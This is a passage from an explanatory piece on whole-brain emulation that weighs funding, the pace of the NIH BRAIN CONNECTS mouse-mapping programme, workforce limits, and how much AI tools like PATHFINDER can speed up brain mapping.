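At current levels of funding, even the cheaper projects would take up much of the field's money. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the world has spent roughly $500 million a year on basic neuroscience over the past 20 years, or about 1 percent of the NIH's annual budget. Schons's ten-year total implies $800 million a year. At $500 million a year, Schons's $100 million project for a fly or fish would cost a fifth of a year's spending, a billion-dollar mouse emulation would take two years' spending, and a first human map at $100 billion would take 200 years'.

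So even if the tools were ready, a human map could take centuries because of its cost. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that a human project would need an international coalition on the scale of CERN or the Human Genome Project. They place the project "in about a decade or more".

BRAIN CONNECTS, the NIH programme described earlier, is the largest public effort on mouse wiring. According to Schons, it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. At a constant rate of a thirtieth every five years, scanning one whole mouse brain would take 150 years. The programme therefore depends on its tools becoming much faster.

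It also depends on political support, which seems to have wavered for the Harvard-led project in early 2025. That August, the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Inventing the Future* (2025) listed the programme's goals for the next ten years. They include a shared, AI-powered store of knowledge, treatments that target particular circuits, and brain-inspired devices, but not a wiring diagram of a whole mouse brain. The document presents BRAIN CONNECTS mainly as a source of data and of background knowledge for treatments.

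The mouse map's absence from a list doesn't mean it has been cancelled, and the roadmap forecasts that large projects will push the programme's data towards exabytes. For now, the programme's archives hold nearly 12 petabytes, about a fortieth of the 500 petabytes that Wellcome allowed for a mouse. The roadmap also says that the programme will take "many steps, but not every step", and that it looks to partners for further scaling. A five-year delay would matter a great deal for Schons's forecast of a mouse emulation in the 2030s, but hardly at all for a forecast that the work will take a century.

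The workforce is small too. If the 500 or so people who work directly on brain emulation did nothing but proofread, a mouse brain would take them 200 years, based on Wellcome's estimate of 100,000 person-years. With PATHFINDER, it would take roughly 3,700 person-years, or about seven years for the same group. Proofreaders don't need to be emulation researchers, so a funded project could hire more of them. People who can prepare a whole brain or keep a custom-built microscope running would be harder to find. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that in a field this small, one person joining or leaving can change its direction. They recommend long-term funding for start-ups and focused research organisations, which can employ engineers for longer than a typical academic grant lasts.

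### Automated research

Artificial intelligence has already changed one of the curves through PATHFINDER, a machine-learning program. It is less clear whether AI can speed up everything else. Besides the slow chemistry mentioned earlier, Schons points out that many of the skills take years or decades of hands-on practice to learn, the equipment is expensive, and there are ethical limits on work with human brain tissue.

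Slow laboratory steps limit how much time faster software can save. Suppose a mapping project takes ten years, six in the laboratory and four at a computer. Software that did all the computer work instantly would still leave six years of laboratory work. To save more time, the project would also have to speed up the laboratory work, for example with robots that handle tissue or more machines running side by side.
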